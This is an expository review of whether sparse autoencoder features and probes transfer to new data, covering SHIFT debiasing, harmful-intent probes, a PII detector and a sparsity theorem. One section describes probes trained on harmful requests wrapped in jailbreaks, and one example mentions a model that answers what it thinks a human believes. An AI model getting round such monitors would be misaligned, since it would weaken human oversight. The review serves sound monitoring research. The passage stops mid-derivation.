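The living-room feature is a difficult case for predicting transfer from descriptions because its description was correct. A careful reader who knew that the sentences would be translated into French would still have ranked it first, as o1 did.

A feature's description summarizes inputs that activate the feature, so it leaves out inputs that should activate it but don't. In this case, those included the French phrase.

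Kantamneni and colleagues showed this gap without a labelled French dataset by having GPT-4o translate the phrase "living room". The translation has the same meaning, so its label is known before anyone runs the model. The same method should work wherever somebody can rewrite positive examples in the form of the target data without changing their meaning. It is harder to use for a concept such as answerability, because moving from passages to equations changes what a positive example is.

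The feature's AUC of 0.64 on French sentences remains unexplained, because a feature that is always zero on them would have an AUC of 0.5. It would score 0.64 if it were active in 28% of the sentences that mention a living room and in none of the others, so perhaps the context activates it in some sentences. Testing the phrase in isolation can reveal a gap in coverage, but it does not measure the gap's size in running text.

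Descriptions can also make a useful feature look irrelevant. The best single feature for recognising Italian places had an AUC of 0.989, but GPT-4o described it as responding to names of researchers and scientific authors. Anyone pruning by description would have discarded it. The punctuation feature was also wrongly described, as "statistical or numerical data and measurements", and the researchers worked out what it did from the text that activated it. Reading these activating examples is slower than reading a description, but it can correct this kind of error. The living-room error would remain, because the French examples are missing from the activating examples too.

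In one case, a feature's meaning was more informative than its source score, and choosing by the score alone would have undervalued the feature. It seemed to respond to ungrammatical text but had an AUC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of its apparent errors were ungrammatical sentences mislabelled as grammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature was more accurate than the dense probe. Some of this advantage is automatic, because a classifier that follows the original labels less closely will do better where they are wrong. Over all the corrected labels, the two were about equally accurate.

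### How often a feature responds to text that fits

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measure a feature's *sensitivity*, which descriptions omit. Sensitivity is the probability that a feature is active on text similar to the examples that activate it. For each feature, they collect 15 short activating excerpts and have GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts like them. They estimate sensitivity as the share of new texts that activate the feature.

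The prompt for generating new texts omits the feature's description because, if a text based on a bad description fails to activate the feature, the problem could be either the description or the feature. In early trials, including descriptions also made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

Most features with high description scores were active on more than half of the new texts. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features, 1,347 of those tested had description scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) on a fifth or fewer. These shares are small, but the description scores gave no indication that these features would do poorly. Across all the features tested, the correlation between description score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

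The true share of insensitive features could be higher, because Tian and colleagues tested only features that were active at least 15 times in two million tokens and that still responded when the surrounding text was cut short. These requirements excluded nearly four fifths of the sample in this SAE. Features that depend on long context, as a feature for answerability might, would be especially likely to be excluded.

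To check whether the language model had simply written bad imitations, the researchers showed annotators activating examples alongside a new text, without revealing its source. The annotators judged 79% of the failed imitations indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% for real activating text. Only one of the 62 failed imitations seemed unrelated.

Sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, and it fell in all seven SAE designs tested. This is consistent with splitting and absorption causing features in larger SAEs to miss more of the inputs they should fire on, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

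None of this measures transfer, because the new texts imitate the old ones. The living-room feature could have perfect sensitivity in English and still never activate on French text. But the method is easy to adapt. Someone with a few unlabelled target texts could prompt the language model to express the same content in the style of those texts, then count how often the feature activates. They could score every feature this way in advance, then compare the scores with the features' target AUCs.

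### Descriptions tested in another language

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) comes close to this test. Serbian has two scripts, Latin and Cyrillic, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. Karne took 300 sentences with professional translations and looked for features of Gemma 3 27B that were active at the end of both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. Such a feature stays active when the language, script and wording change, so there is good reason to think it tracks meaning. Karne then retrieved the features' descriptions from Neuronpedia and kept only those that described content rather than a language or a surface property of the text.

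If such a description is right, the feature should also be active on the Serbian version of the sentence. The features failed to activate on the Serbian versions up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. They failed on Serbian in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as on Serbian in Latin script, though the two versions differ only in script. The gap between Serbian and English grew in later layers. Karne treats the size of this gap as an upper bound, because selecting the features with English and Russian sentences favoured those languages.

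In a side check more relevant to prediction, Karne repeated the analysis but kept the features whose descriptions concerned surface form, and the miss rates of the two analyses were statistically indistinguishable. If descriptions predicted which features still respond after translation, removing the surface features should have lowered the miss rate. The check is weak because every feature in the pool had already responded to both English and Russian, and surface features that do so may be few or badly described. Karne also counted only misses and did not test whether the features stay inactive on unrelated Serbian sentences, so the study gives no AUC.

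Karne attributes the misses to descriptions reflecting how a feature behaves in the languages and scripts that the model saw most in training. The misses did correlate with estimates of how much of each language and script the training data contained. If this is right, checking how familiar the model is with the target text may help predict transfer more than rereading the description.

Some features transfer well beyond French or Serbian. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on text activations from Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the features also responded to images. A feature for security vulnerabilities was active on both abstract discussion of them and vulnerable code. These observations, which the researchers call very preliminary, show that a description can hold far outside the training data, but not how a reader could have distinguished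 these features from the living-room one.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues that using human understanding to allow or block particular features is a fair test of interpretability, but merely limiting a probe to a few features is not. He thinks interpretability is mostly valuable when no available data separates the behaviour people want from the behaviour they don't. For example, a model might have learned to give either the answer it believes or the answer it thinks the human believes. If the two always coincide in the training data, people can't use the labels to tell which one the model learned, but they might be able to tell by reading its features. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that this would arise much in practice, because people could put the effort into creating better data instead.

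Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built a method for this situation, called SHIFT. It has four steps:

1. Find the features that most affect a trained classifier's output, using gradients to estimate what would happen if each were set to zero.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero inside the model.
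4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same source data with those features still switched off.

They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The source data contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. The target data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. For Pythia-70m, the classifier depended mainly on 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. For Gemma 2 2B, they removed 43 of 46. They made these decisions without labelled target data. The table gives accuracy in percent on the balanced data, and "worst" is the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession.

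| Method | Pythia, all | Pythia, worst | Gemma, all | Gemma, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Features removed using target labels | 88.5 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 56.7 |
| Classifier trained on target labels | 93.0 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

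Removing random features changed almost nothing, but this is a weak control because most features in a dictionary have little influence on the classifier. For a more informative comparison, the researchers used target labels to choose the same number of features, removing those that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced data. On Pythia, choosing features by human judgement worked as well as this method overall and better for the worst group. On Gemma, it came fairly close.

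Reading feature descriptions worked much better here than in the pruning experiment, probably in part because the two classifiers failed for different reasons. The biography classifier depended on gender features that a reader could recognise and remove. The French living-room probe failed mainly because its best feature didn't activate, and removing other features can't make it activate.

Bias in Bios may also be too easy a test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that much of the effect on Pythia comes from features of individual words. Removing only the ten features in the SAE for the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined any words, gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% for the worst group. Removing only the other 45 features gave 84% and 58.5%.

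The post's author then trained an ordinary probe, without an SAE, on the biased biographies after deleting pronouns and gendered titles. At layer 1, this probe reached 93.7%, with 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. At layer 4, the layer used for SHIFT, it reached only 86.5%. The post presents this as a flaw in the dataset, not the method, because an SAE that had learned only individual words could have passed this test.

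Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, and says this lowers his confidence that SHIFT will work on more complicated spurious correlations. He maintains that the conceptual argument still holds, because SHIFT addresses a problem that almost no other technique could solve. Deleting words requires knowing which words are the problem, whereas a person inspecting features might discover a cue that nobody had suspected. But the experiment no longer shows that people can recognise misleading features when the cue is more abstract than "she" or "Mr".

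An automated benchmark based on SHIFT removes the features most associated with an unwanted attribute and measures how much of a probe's bias disappears. It does not settle the matter either. Chanin found that its score can fall as an SAE trains, which, taken at face value, would mean that training makes the SAE worse. When the benchmark removed many features, its score was negatively correlated with the true quality of synthetic SAEs. The benchmark also selects features by their association with the attribute, so it leaves out the human judgement that Marks wants to test. The post on word deletion suggests using SHIFT to improve a probe for deception, which would be a harder test because there is no obvious list of words to delete.

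## Whether using only a few features helps a classifier transfer

SHIFT requires a person to read a classifier's features and remove the misleading ones. An easier approach is to limit how many features the classifier can use, without reading any of them, and hope the misleading ones drop out. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), expecting it to work.

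They divide what a probe can learn from its source data into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise is specific to the training examples, so a probe that learns it does worse even on new examples from the same source. Spurious correlations hold in the source data but not in the target data, while true signal holds in both. With enough training examples a probe learns little noise, and its transfer then depends on how much it relies on spurious correlations. A dense probe can use its many weights to combine many faint spurious correlations. A probe limited to a few SAE features can't, and if the SAE has a feature for the concept, it should be one of those few.

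The argument assumes that the concept is itself one feature or a simple combination of a few. An invented example shows how much depends on this. Take 20 independent features, each with a normal distribution that has the same spread in both classes. If a classifier's average scores for the two classes are $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

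where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Suppose that one feature tracks the concept with $d = 3.6$ on both datasets, while the other 19 are accidental cues with $d = 0.8$ on the source data and 0 on the target data. Or suppose that the concept is spread over all 20 features, each with $d = 0.8$ on the source data, and that ten of them stop working on the target data. In both cases, the classifier that uses all 20 weights each feature by its source $d$, which is the best choice for the source data.

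| Invented case | All 20 features, source AUC | All 20 features, target AUC | Best single feature, source AUC | Best single feature, target AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept is one feature | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Concept is spread over 20 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.61 on average |

A classifier that uses a single feature transfers slightly better if that one feature represents the concept, and much worse if it doesn't. In the second case, the classifier already does badly on the source data, so the problem can be noticed before transfer.

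### The harmful-intent test

Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model, whether or not the model complies. They used activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The source data combined harmful requests from one public collection with ordinary instructions from another. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, texts meant to get past a model's safety training. They also rewrote some as innocent requests, for instance by asking only how many words the harmful text contains. The target data came from other collections and included jailbreaks and innocent rewrites in styles the probes had not seen, as well as harmless prompts that look harmful. The source data provided 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples, and the target data provided 3,850 examples.

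The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on both sets of source data and 0.999 on the target data, where no SAE probe matched it. Smith and colleagues tried Gemma Scope SAEs and versions they had trained further on chat conversations. One-feature probes could not fit even the training data well, although the best feature from the chat-trained SAEs came close to the dense probe in some target tests. Probes with 2 to 50 features did better. With about five or more features, they closed most of the gap with the dense probe, and with about 20 they fitted the source data almost perfectly, but their performance fell more than the dense probe's on the target data. Training the SAEs on chat closed about half of the gap between the SAE probes and the dense probe. The post shows the SAE probes' scores only in plots.

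The method of choosing the features made little difference. One method took the features with the largest difference in mean value between the classes. The other used an L1 penalty on the classifier's weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and then refitted the classifier on the remaining features without the penalty.

This is a clear failure on a task that people care about, but the dense probe scored 0.999, so a sparse probe could at best have tied. The researchers had also removed some of the spurious correlations that sparsity was supposed to guard against. In an early version of the data, the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions, and one of the features that best separated them seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers normalised the formatting before the final comparison, which helped the dense probe too. They acknowledge that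 this puts SAEs at a slight disadvantage.

The question-mark feature is also evidence against the original argument. Limiting the number of features helps only if the spurious ones are less predictive on the source data than the true ones. Here, a search for the few most predictive features found a spurious one, and a classifier with only a few features depends heavily on each of them.

### Whether the concept or the SAE was at fault

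Smith and colleagues suggest four explanations and guess that several of them apply:

- Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, even for a perfect SAE.
- It may be such a combination, but the SAE has not learned the component concepts cleanly.
- The SAE may lack some of the directions that the probe needs.
- The SAE may represent the spurious patterns as well as the true ones, in which case a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the true ones.

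A commenter on the post suggested a subtler version of the first explanation. The model may have its own concept of harmful intent that closely but not perfectly matches the labels. Even if an SAE captured that concept exactly, a sparse probe would still have to correct for the difference.

One of the team's experiments shows that the SAE itself caused at least part of the poor transfer. They trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector, which places no limit on the number of features. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it scored 0.0018 lower on held-out source data and 0.048 lower on the target data. For the chat-trained SAEs, the drops were 0.0024 and 0.039. The reconstruction therefore lacks information that matters much more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones, and no choice of features could restore it.

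Artificial data can separate the two kinds of fault because the researcher chooses the concepts. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), each concept is a single known direction, so the sparsity argument's assumption is true by construction. Dense probes reached a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. An SAE can therefore do worse than a dense probe even when the concept is a single direction. These scores come from familiar data, so they do not measure transfer.

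*Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests transfer to new combinations of concepts in artificial data with many more concepts than its toy example. Sparse coding with the true directions, followed by a linear classifier, reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations. With no more than 500 concepts, sparse coding with learned directions scored 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a dense probe. SAE features had no consistent advantage over the original activations at any scale. Replacing an SAE's encoder with sparse coding while keeping its directions barely improved the result, so the researchers think the directions are the problem.

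This is the best support for the idea behind sparse probes. With the right dictionary, a sparse representation can transfer much better than a dense probe. But real SAEs may not learn that dictionary, and newer designs have not yet helped much on real text. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a design that clearly beat its baselines on a small probing benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues.

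### The dispute between Marks and Nanda

Marks thinks the harmful-intent experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of reasonable concepts, which is different from the claim it was meant to test. He does not see this as fundamentally a claim about SAEs, or even about neural networks. Even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, he would not necessarily expect sparse probes to transfer much better than dense ones. He thought the claim about classifiers might have been true, though he found the arguments for it somewhat weak, and he considered the negative result valuable for that reason. But he objected to presenting the result as a limitation of SAEs in particular.

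Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind authors, replied that this result was not the team's only reason for turning away from SAE research. Other practical applications had also failed, and SAEs had known defects such as absorption and missing features. He still counted the result against SAEs. He would have been happy with a sparse probe slightly worse than the dense one, but he argued that a large gap means the SAE failed to find the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck".

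Marks is right about the sparse probes, because their failure has at least two possible causes. His objection does not apply to the reconstruction experiment, where the target score falls even without a limit on features. For someone choosing a detector, though, the cause matters less than whether the detector transfers. Limiting the number of features did not improve transfer here, and Kantamneni and colleagues also found that their SAE probes transferred worse overall than dense ones.

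### Studies in which SAE features transferred better

The idea looked more promising in 2024, when Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic published *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts about biology to separate harmful ones from harmless ones. The classifier on SAE features used an L1 penalty, and the one on raw activations used an L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without removing them. On a synthetic test set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64, the classifier on SAE features had an AUC of 0.96 and the one on raw activations had 0.90. The gap was smaller on the untranslated test set.

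On prompts written by people, however, raw activations did slightly better. The L1 penalty also failed to exclude an obvious spurious feature, which was active on instructions about academic formatting and which the classifier used as evidence of harmlessness. Adding such instructions to harmful prompts misled both classifiers. Bricken and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary.

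A stronger positive result comes from a commercial product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The detector was trained on synthetic data, because user privacy ruled out training on real messages, and was tested on real messages in English and Japanese.

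The detector reads activations from layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B through an SAE with 32,768 features and classifies every token separately. Goodfire compared it with several alternatives trained on the same data:

- classifiers on the raw activations, using random forests or XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees;
- attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, on either raw activations or SAE features;
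- DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task.

Goodfire mainly measured recall, because missing a detail is the more serious error. The SAE detector had higher recall on real messages than the other probes, and its recall fell much less than that of the raw-activation probes when moved from synthetic to real text. It matched DeBERTa when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, but did worse when covering half of them was enough. Its F1 score was 96%, compared with 51% for asking the same Llama model to find the details.

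This is good evidence that SAE features can transfer better than raw activations in practice. It is not evidence that using only a few of them helps, because the detector is a random forest with access to all 32,768. Only a few features are active on any one token, but the classifier as a whole can use any number of features.

The same is true of the best-known result on images. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on altered versions with the same labels. They compared the original output of three image models with the SAE features computed from it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

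| Model | Input to classifier | New photographs | Sketches | Difficult photographs | Artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Original | 75.00 | 62.18 | 58.19 | 75.15 |
| DINOv2 | SAE features | 75.46 | 63.38 | 61.83 | 66.31 |
| CLIP | Original | 70.16 | 53.50 | 42.07 | 57.54 |
| CLIP | SAE features | 72.54 | 53.83 | 39.56 | 55.77 |
| ResNet | Original | 68.61 | 28.75 | 5.00 | 27.34 |
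| ResNet | SAE features | 66.38 | 25.37 | 2.61 | 23.21 |

Olson and colleagues say that SAE features do better than the original embeddings on shifted data. That holds for three of the four shifts with DINOv2 and two with CLIP. But with SAE features, DINOv2 loses almost nine points on artistic renditions, ResNet does worse throughout, and the unweighted average over the four shifts is lower for every model. The researchers also lacked the computing power to tune the baseline classifiers, and tuning might have raised the baseline scores. An SAE trained without the sparsity penalty gave results similar to those for the original embeddings, which suggests that sparsity had some effect.

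### What could explain the opposite results

Goodfire was surprised by its result and suggests that its shift was larger than those in earlier work. The harmful-intent shift hardly hurt the dense probe, so an SAE had little to improve. But the kind of shift can't fully explain the different results, because Anthropic and Goodfire both trained on synthetic text and tested on text written by people, and they got opposite results. Translation helped the SAE features in Anthropic's study but ruined the living-room feature.

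The studies also differ in how they combine values from many tokens into one score for a prompt. Bricken and colleagues found that taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt let features beat raw activations on synthetic text, but reading only the last token worked better on the human-written prompts. They suggest that taking the highest value gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, and so more accidental patterns to fit. Smith and colleagues found only a small difference between the two methods, perhaps because Gemma gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message. Goodfire avoided the issue by classifying single tokens.

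A comparison can give SAEs an apparent advantage if it uses more tokens for them than for the competing probe. Gallifant and colleagues reported that SAE features outperformed probes on the model's hidden state, but they summed the features over all tokens and gave the competing probe only the last token. Some of the gain may come from using the whole text.

Goodfire's result also depends on how strong the baseline is. A decision tree splits on one input at a time. This suits SAE features, which may each correspond to a concept, but not raw activations, where a concept is a direction across many entries. When Bricken and colleagues used decision trees for both, features beat raw activations, though both did worse than ordinary linear classifiers. Goodfire tried logistic regression too, but reports that XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the best classifier for raw activations.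 If it chose XGBoost based on synthetic data, a linear probe might still have transferred better. The SAE detector also beat the attention probe that used SAE features, so its success depends partly on the random forest.

Goodfire's SAE had eight times as many features as the activation vector has entries, compared with 32 times in most earlier work. Goodfire expects larger SAEs to split concepts more finely and therefore to transfer worse when training data are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, offer some support, since an SAE with 262,000 features did worse than one with about 16,000 in their spam-detection task on Gemma 2 9B. But the larger SAE also had fewer features active at a time (259 against 408), so either difference could explain the result. They note that Kantamneni and colleagues found only a small disadvantage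 for larger SAEs but a significant advantage for SAEs with more active features, whereas one would expect fewer active features to help if sparser were simply better. In Anthropic's study, an SAE with a million features on a larger model gave the same mixed pattern as the smaller one.

No study has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. Positive results continue to appear. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, OpenAI, 2025) reports that SAE-based probes outperformed raw-activation probes when inference compute was limited. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that a small set of features detected toxicity without a trained classifier, and that some of those features transferred well from English to other languages. Toxicity may be a concept for which the SAE has suitable features, as the sparsity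 argument requires.

### Why sparsity does not rank features

The number of features a classifier uses can help someone choose between a probe with five features and one with 500, but it can't help them choose a single feature to use as a detector, because every candidate gets the same score.

Strengthening an L1 penalty removes features one after another, so features can be ranked by how late they are removed. Because the penalty is applied while fitting to source labels, this ranking is another measure of how well each feature fits the source data. It differs from ranking by source AUC mainly in dropping features that duplicate others. The question-mark feature would probably have been removed late.

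Individual features differ in how often they are active, and one might prefer the rarer ones as more specific. Smith and colleagues found that frequently active features had worse description scores on average in every SAE they examined, but they did not compare frequency with transfer. Rarer features could transfer better or worse. A feature may be rare because it responds to one precise concept, or because it covers only a small part of a broader one, as the feature for "living room" in English does.

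Comparing sparse and dense probes on the source data can still show whether ranking the features is worthwhile. For harmful intent, no single feature came close to the dense probe on the training data, which suggested from the start that the SAE had no single feature for the concept. Finding a feature that does come close is much less informative, as the living-room feature showed.

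## Comparing a feature's activity on old and new data

Unlabelled target text is often easy to get. A company that wants to monitor its chatbot, for example, may have millions of conversations. It can run the model and the SAE on them and record how often each candidate feature is active and how large its values are. It can then try to predict whether a feature will still work from its *overlap*, the similarity between the feature's activity on the source data and on the target data. Unlike a limit on the number of features, overlap gives each feature its own score. It also takes some account of where the feature will be used, which source accuracy does not.

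### What activity reveals about error

Suppose that a one-feature probe labels an input positive whenever the feature is active. If $a$ is the feature's value, the probe's error rate on the target data is

$$\text{target error} = \sum_a P_{\text{target}}(a)\; P_{\text{target}}(\text{error} \mid a)$$

Here $P_{\text{target}}(a)$ is the share of target inputs on which the feature has the value $a$, and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate it. The conditional error, $P_{\text{target}}(\text{error} \mid a)$, is the share of those inputs that the probe gets wrong. It can't be estimated from unlabelled inputs alone, however many there are.

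In an invented example, a feature is active on 20% of source inputs. The probe is wrong on 2% of the inputs where the feature is active and 1% of those where it is inactive, so the source error is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.2%. The table shows possible results on four target datasets.

| Target data (invented) | Share active | Error when active | Error when silent | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
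| More activity, same conditional errors | 50% | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| No activity, half the inputs positive | 0% | – | 50% | 50% |
| No activity, no positive inputs | 0% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Same activity, but only on negatives; 20% positive | 20% | 100% | 25% | 40% |

The largest rise in activity barely reduces the probe's accuracy. When the feature stops activating on a target set that is half positive, the fall in activity from 20% to zero is a useful warning. But activity would also fall to zero on a target set with no positives, where the probe makes no mistakes. In the last case, the feature is active exactly as often as before, but the probe is wrong on 40% of the inputs.

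The conditional error can change even under covariate shift, where every input keeps its label. A single feature value captures little of what is in the input, so very different inputs can have the same value, and the mix of inputs with that value can change between the old and new data. For example, almost none of the English sentences on which the living-room feature is zero are about living rooms, but many of the French ones are.

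Activity becomes more informative if somebody can estimate the share of positives in the target data, even without knowing which inputs they are. Call that share $p$ and the share of active inputs $q$. Then

$$|p - q| \;\le\; \text{target error} \;\le\; \min(p + q,\; 2 - p - q)$$

If a feature never fires on the target set and half the target examples are positive, the lower and upper limits on its error are both 50%. When $p$ and $q$ are both 20%, the error can be anywhere from 0 to 40%, so it can vary widely even when the two rates match exactly.

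The AUC has a similar ceiling. If higher values count as evidence for the concept and the fraction of inputs on which the feature is active, $q$, is below the fraction that are positive, $p$, its AUC is at most $(1 + q/p)/2$. If half the target inputs are positive, a feature active on 14% of inputs can't have an AUC above 0.64. Its AUC could be much lower if it is active on negative inputs. Overlap can therefore rule out some features, but the remaining ones may still fail to transfer.

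### A theorem about rules that use few inputs

Under stronger assumptions, matching unlabelled data does guarantee transfer. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) consider a network trained to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The network may have learned to recognise cats whatever the pixel's colour, or it may have learned a rule that does so when the pixel is red but reverses its answers when the pixel is yellow. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but they prefer the one that depends on fewer parts of the input.

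They call these parts features, but they mean things such as pixels or answers on a form. "Coordinates" avoids confusion with SAE features. Their main theorem for sparse rules makes these assumptions:

- Each input has $n$ coordinates, and the true label is a function $g$ of at most $k$ of them.
- The learned rule $h$ also uses at most $k$ coordinates, and it labels all $m$ source examples correctly. The examples are independent draws from the source distribution.
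- For any fixed choice of $k$ coordinates, the available rules have a VC dimension of at most $d$. This is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way, and it measures their flexibility.
- The coordinates used by $g$ or $h$ have the same joint distribution in the source and target data. All other coordinates may change arbitrarily.

Suppose that the number of source examples satisfies

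$$m \;\ge\; C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

for a certain constant $C$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of examples, every such rule $h$ has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on every target distribution that meets the last condition.

Whether $h$ and $g$ disagree on an input depends only on the coordinates that at least one of them uses. Those coordinates have the same joint distribution in both datasets, so $h$ and $g$ disagree at the same rate in both. The source error is small by a classic result of learning theory, which completes the proof.

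The term $k \log n$ accounts for the search for the right coordinates, and it grows slowly with $n$. For a rule that uses one coordinate, going from 16,000 candidates to 131,000 raises $\log n$ only from 9.7 to 11.8. If the theorem applied to SAE features, a large dictionary would not be much of an obstacle by itself.

A rule that fits the source data can fail on the target data even if the coordinates that determine the true label keep their distribution. Suppose the label equals $x_1$, which has the same distribution in both datasets, while $x_2$ is always 0 in the source data and always 1 in the target data. The rule "$x_1$, reversed if $x_2$ is 1" then makes no errors on the source data but is always wrong on the target data.

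Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for approximate overlap, which requires anything common in the target data to appear at least sometimes in the source data. For some fixed $r$ between 0 and 1, any event that involves only the coordinates that $g$ or $h$ uses and has a target probability of at least $\epsilon$ must have a source probability at least $r$ times as large. The required number of examples grows roughly in proportion to $1/r$.

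They tested the idea on US census records by training a classifier to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with California as the source and Texas as the target. The data had 711 columns, 424 of them outside the usual set for this task. They varied the strength of an L1 penalty to control how many columns the classifier used. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes.

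| Columns used (mean) | California, held out | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.825 | 0.817 |
| 102 | 0.875 | 0.868 |
| 311 | 0.877 | 0.865 |
| 672 | 0.877 | 0.829 |
| 702 | 0.876 | 0.773 |

Accuracy in California hardly changed between 102 and 702 columns, so it gave no hint of the collapse in Texas, but a comparison of unlabelled data did. Aaronson and colleagues measured how much each column's distribution differed between the two states. The largest difference among the columns in use rose at around 100 columns, about where accuracy in Texas peaked.

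They present this as an association and not as a test of the theorem, because they compared columns one at a time and don't know which columns determine income. Their preparation of the data may also have contributed to it. Some columns stand for categories found only in California, and these are zero for every Texan. Comparing activity easily identifies such columns, much as it would identify an SAE feature that stops activating on new data.

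### Why the theorem does not cover SAE features

An SAE feature's meaning isn't fixed across datasets, because its value is the output of a learned encoder that may stop tracking the concept on unfamiliar text. This differs from census data, where a column such as age means the same thing in California and Texas.

If SAE features are the coordinates, the theorem requires the true label to depend on at most $k$ of them, by the same rule in both datasets. For "living room", the English data may nearly satisfy this with a single feature. In French, the same feature value can occur with either label, so the assumption fails.

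Measuring overlap on the candidate feature alone can favour the wrong feature. In the invented example, the feature whose activity rises from 20% to 50% has a ratio $r$ of 0.4, if its values when active keep the same distribution. The feature that stops activating has a ratio of 0.8, because it was already often inactive in the source data. It therefore has the better overlap by this measure, although its error is 50% and the other feature's is 1.5%. The theorem avoids this mistake only because it also requires overlap on the coordinates that determine the true label, which are unknown.

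Aaronson and colleagues have another version that does not assume a perfect rule. If $h$ has the lowest error on enough source examples, then

$$\text{target error of } h \;\le\; \frac{\text{opt} + \text{joint}}{r} + \epsilon$$

"Opt" is the lowest source error any available rule can achieve, and "joint" is the lowest sum of source and target error any single rule can achieve. With one-feature probes, "joint" is small only if the dictionary contains a feature that works on both datasets. Checking for such a feature requires target labels, so the bound does not remove the original difficulty.

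The bound suggests a useful check. It requires the *joint* activity of $h$ and the best feature to overlap between the two datasets. Suppose the two features are nearly always active together on the source data, but often only the best feature is active on the target data. That combination was almost absent from the source data, so $r$ is close to zero and the bound no longer gives a guarantee. Comparing a handful of candidates can reveal such divergence without labels. If two probes disagree on 40% of the target inputs, at least one must have an error of 20% or more, because one of the two is wrong each time they disagree. The check doesn't show which probe is wrong, and it finds nothing if all the candidates fail together.

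Another version covers rules that depend on a few directions in the input instead of a few coordinates. This is closer to how an SAE works, because the value of a ReLU or JumpReLU feature depends on the activation vector only along the direction of its encoder row. But the overlap must also hold along the directions that determine the true label. If a model represented French living rooms along a direction that English text hardly uses, the condition would fail along that direction, and nobody would have known to check it.

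### New combinations of familiar concepts

In the toy example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, the source data pair concept 2 with either concept 1 or concept 3, and the target data contain only the missing pair, 1 and 3. The example's geometry shows how a detector can misread a concept it seems to have learned. The activation vector has two entries. When concept $i$ is present, its strength $z_i$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the task is to determine whether $z_1$ is above one half.

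A linear rule that is perfect on the source data has to ignore concept 2, because concept 2 accompanies concept 1 at every possible strength. The rule has only two entries, so ignoring concept 2 fixes its direction, and it cannot also ignore concept 3. Its accuracy on the new data follows from the angles between the concepts' directions. The accuracy is 75% if the directions are 120 degrees apart and concept 1's direction is twice as long as the others.

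In that case, the rule's score works out as

$$z_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}z_3$$

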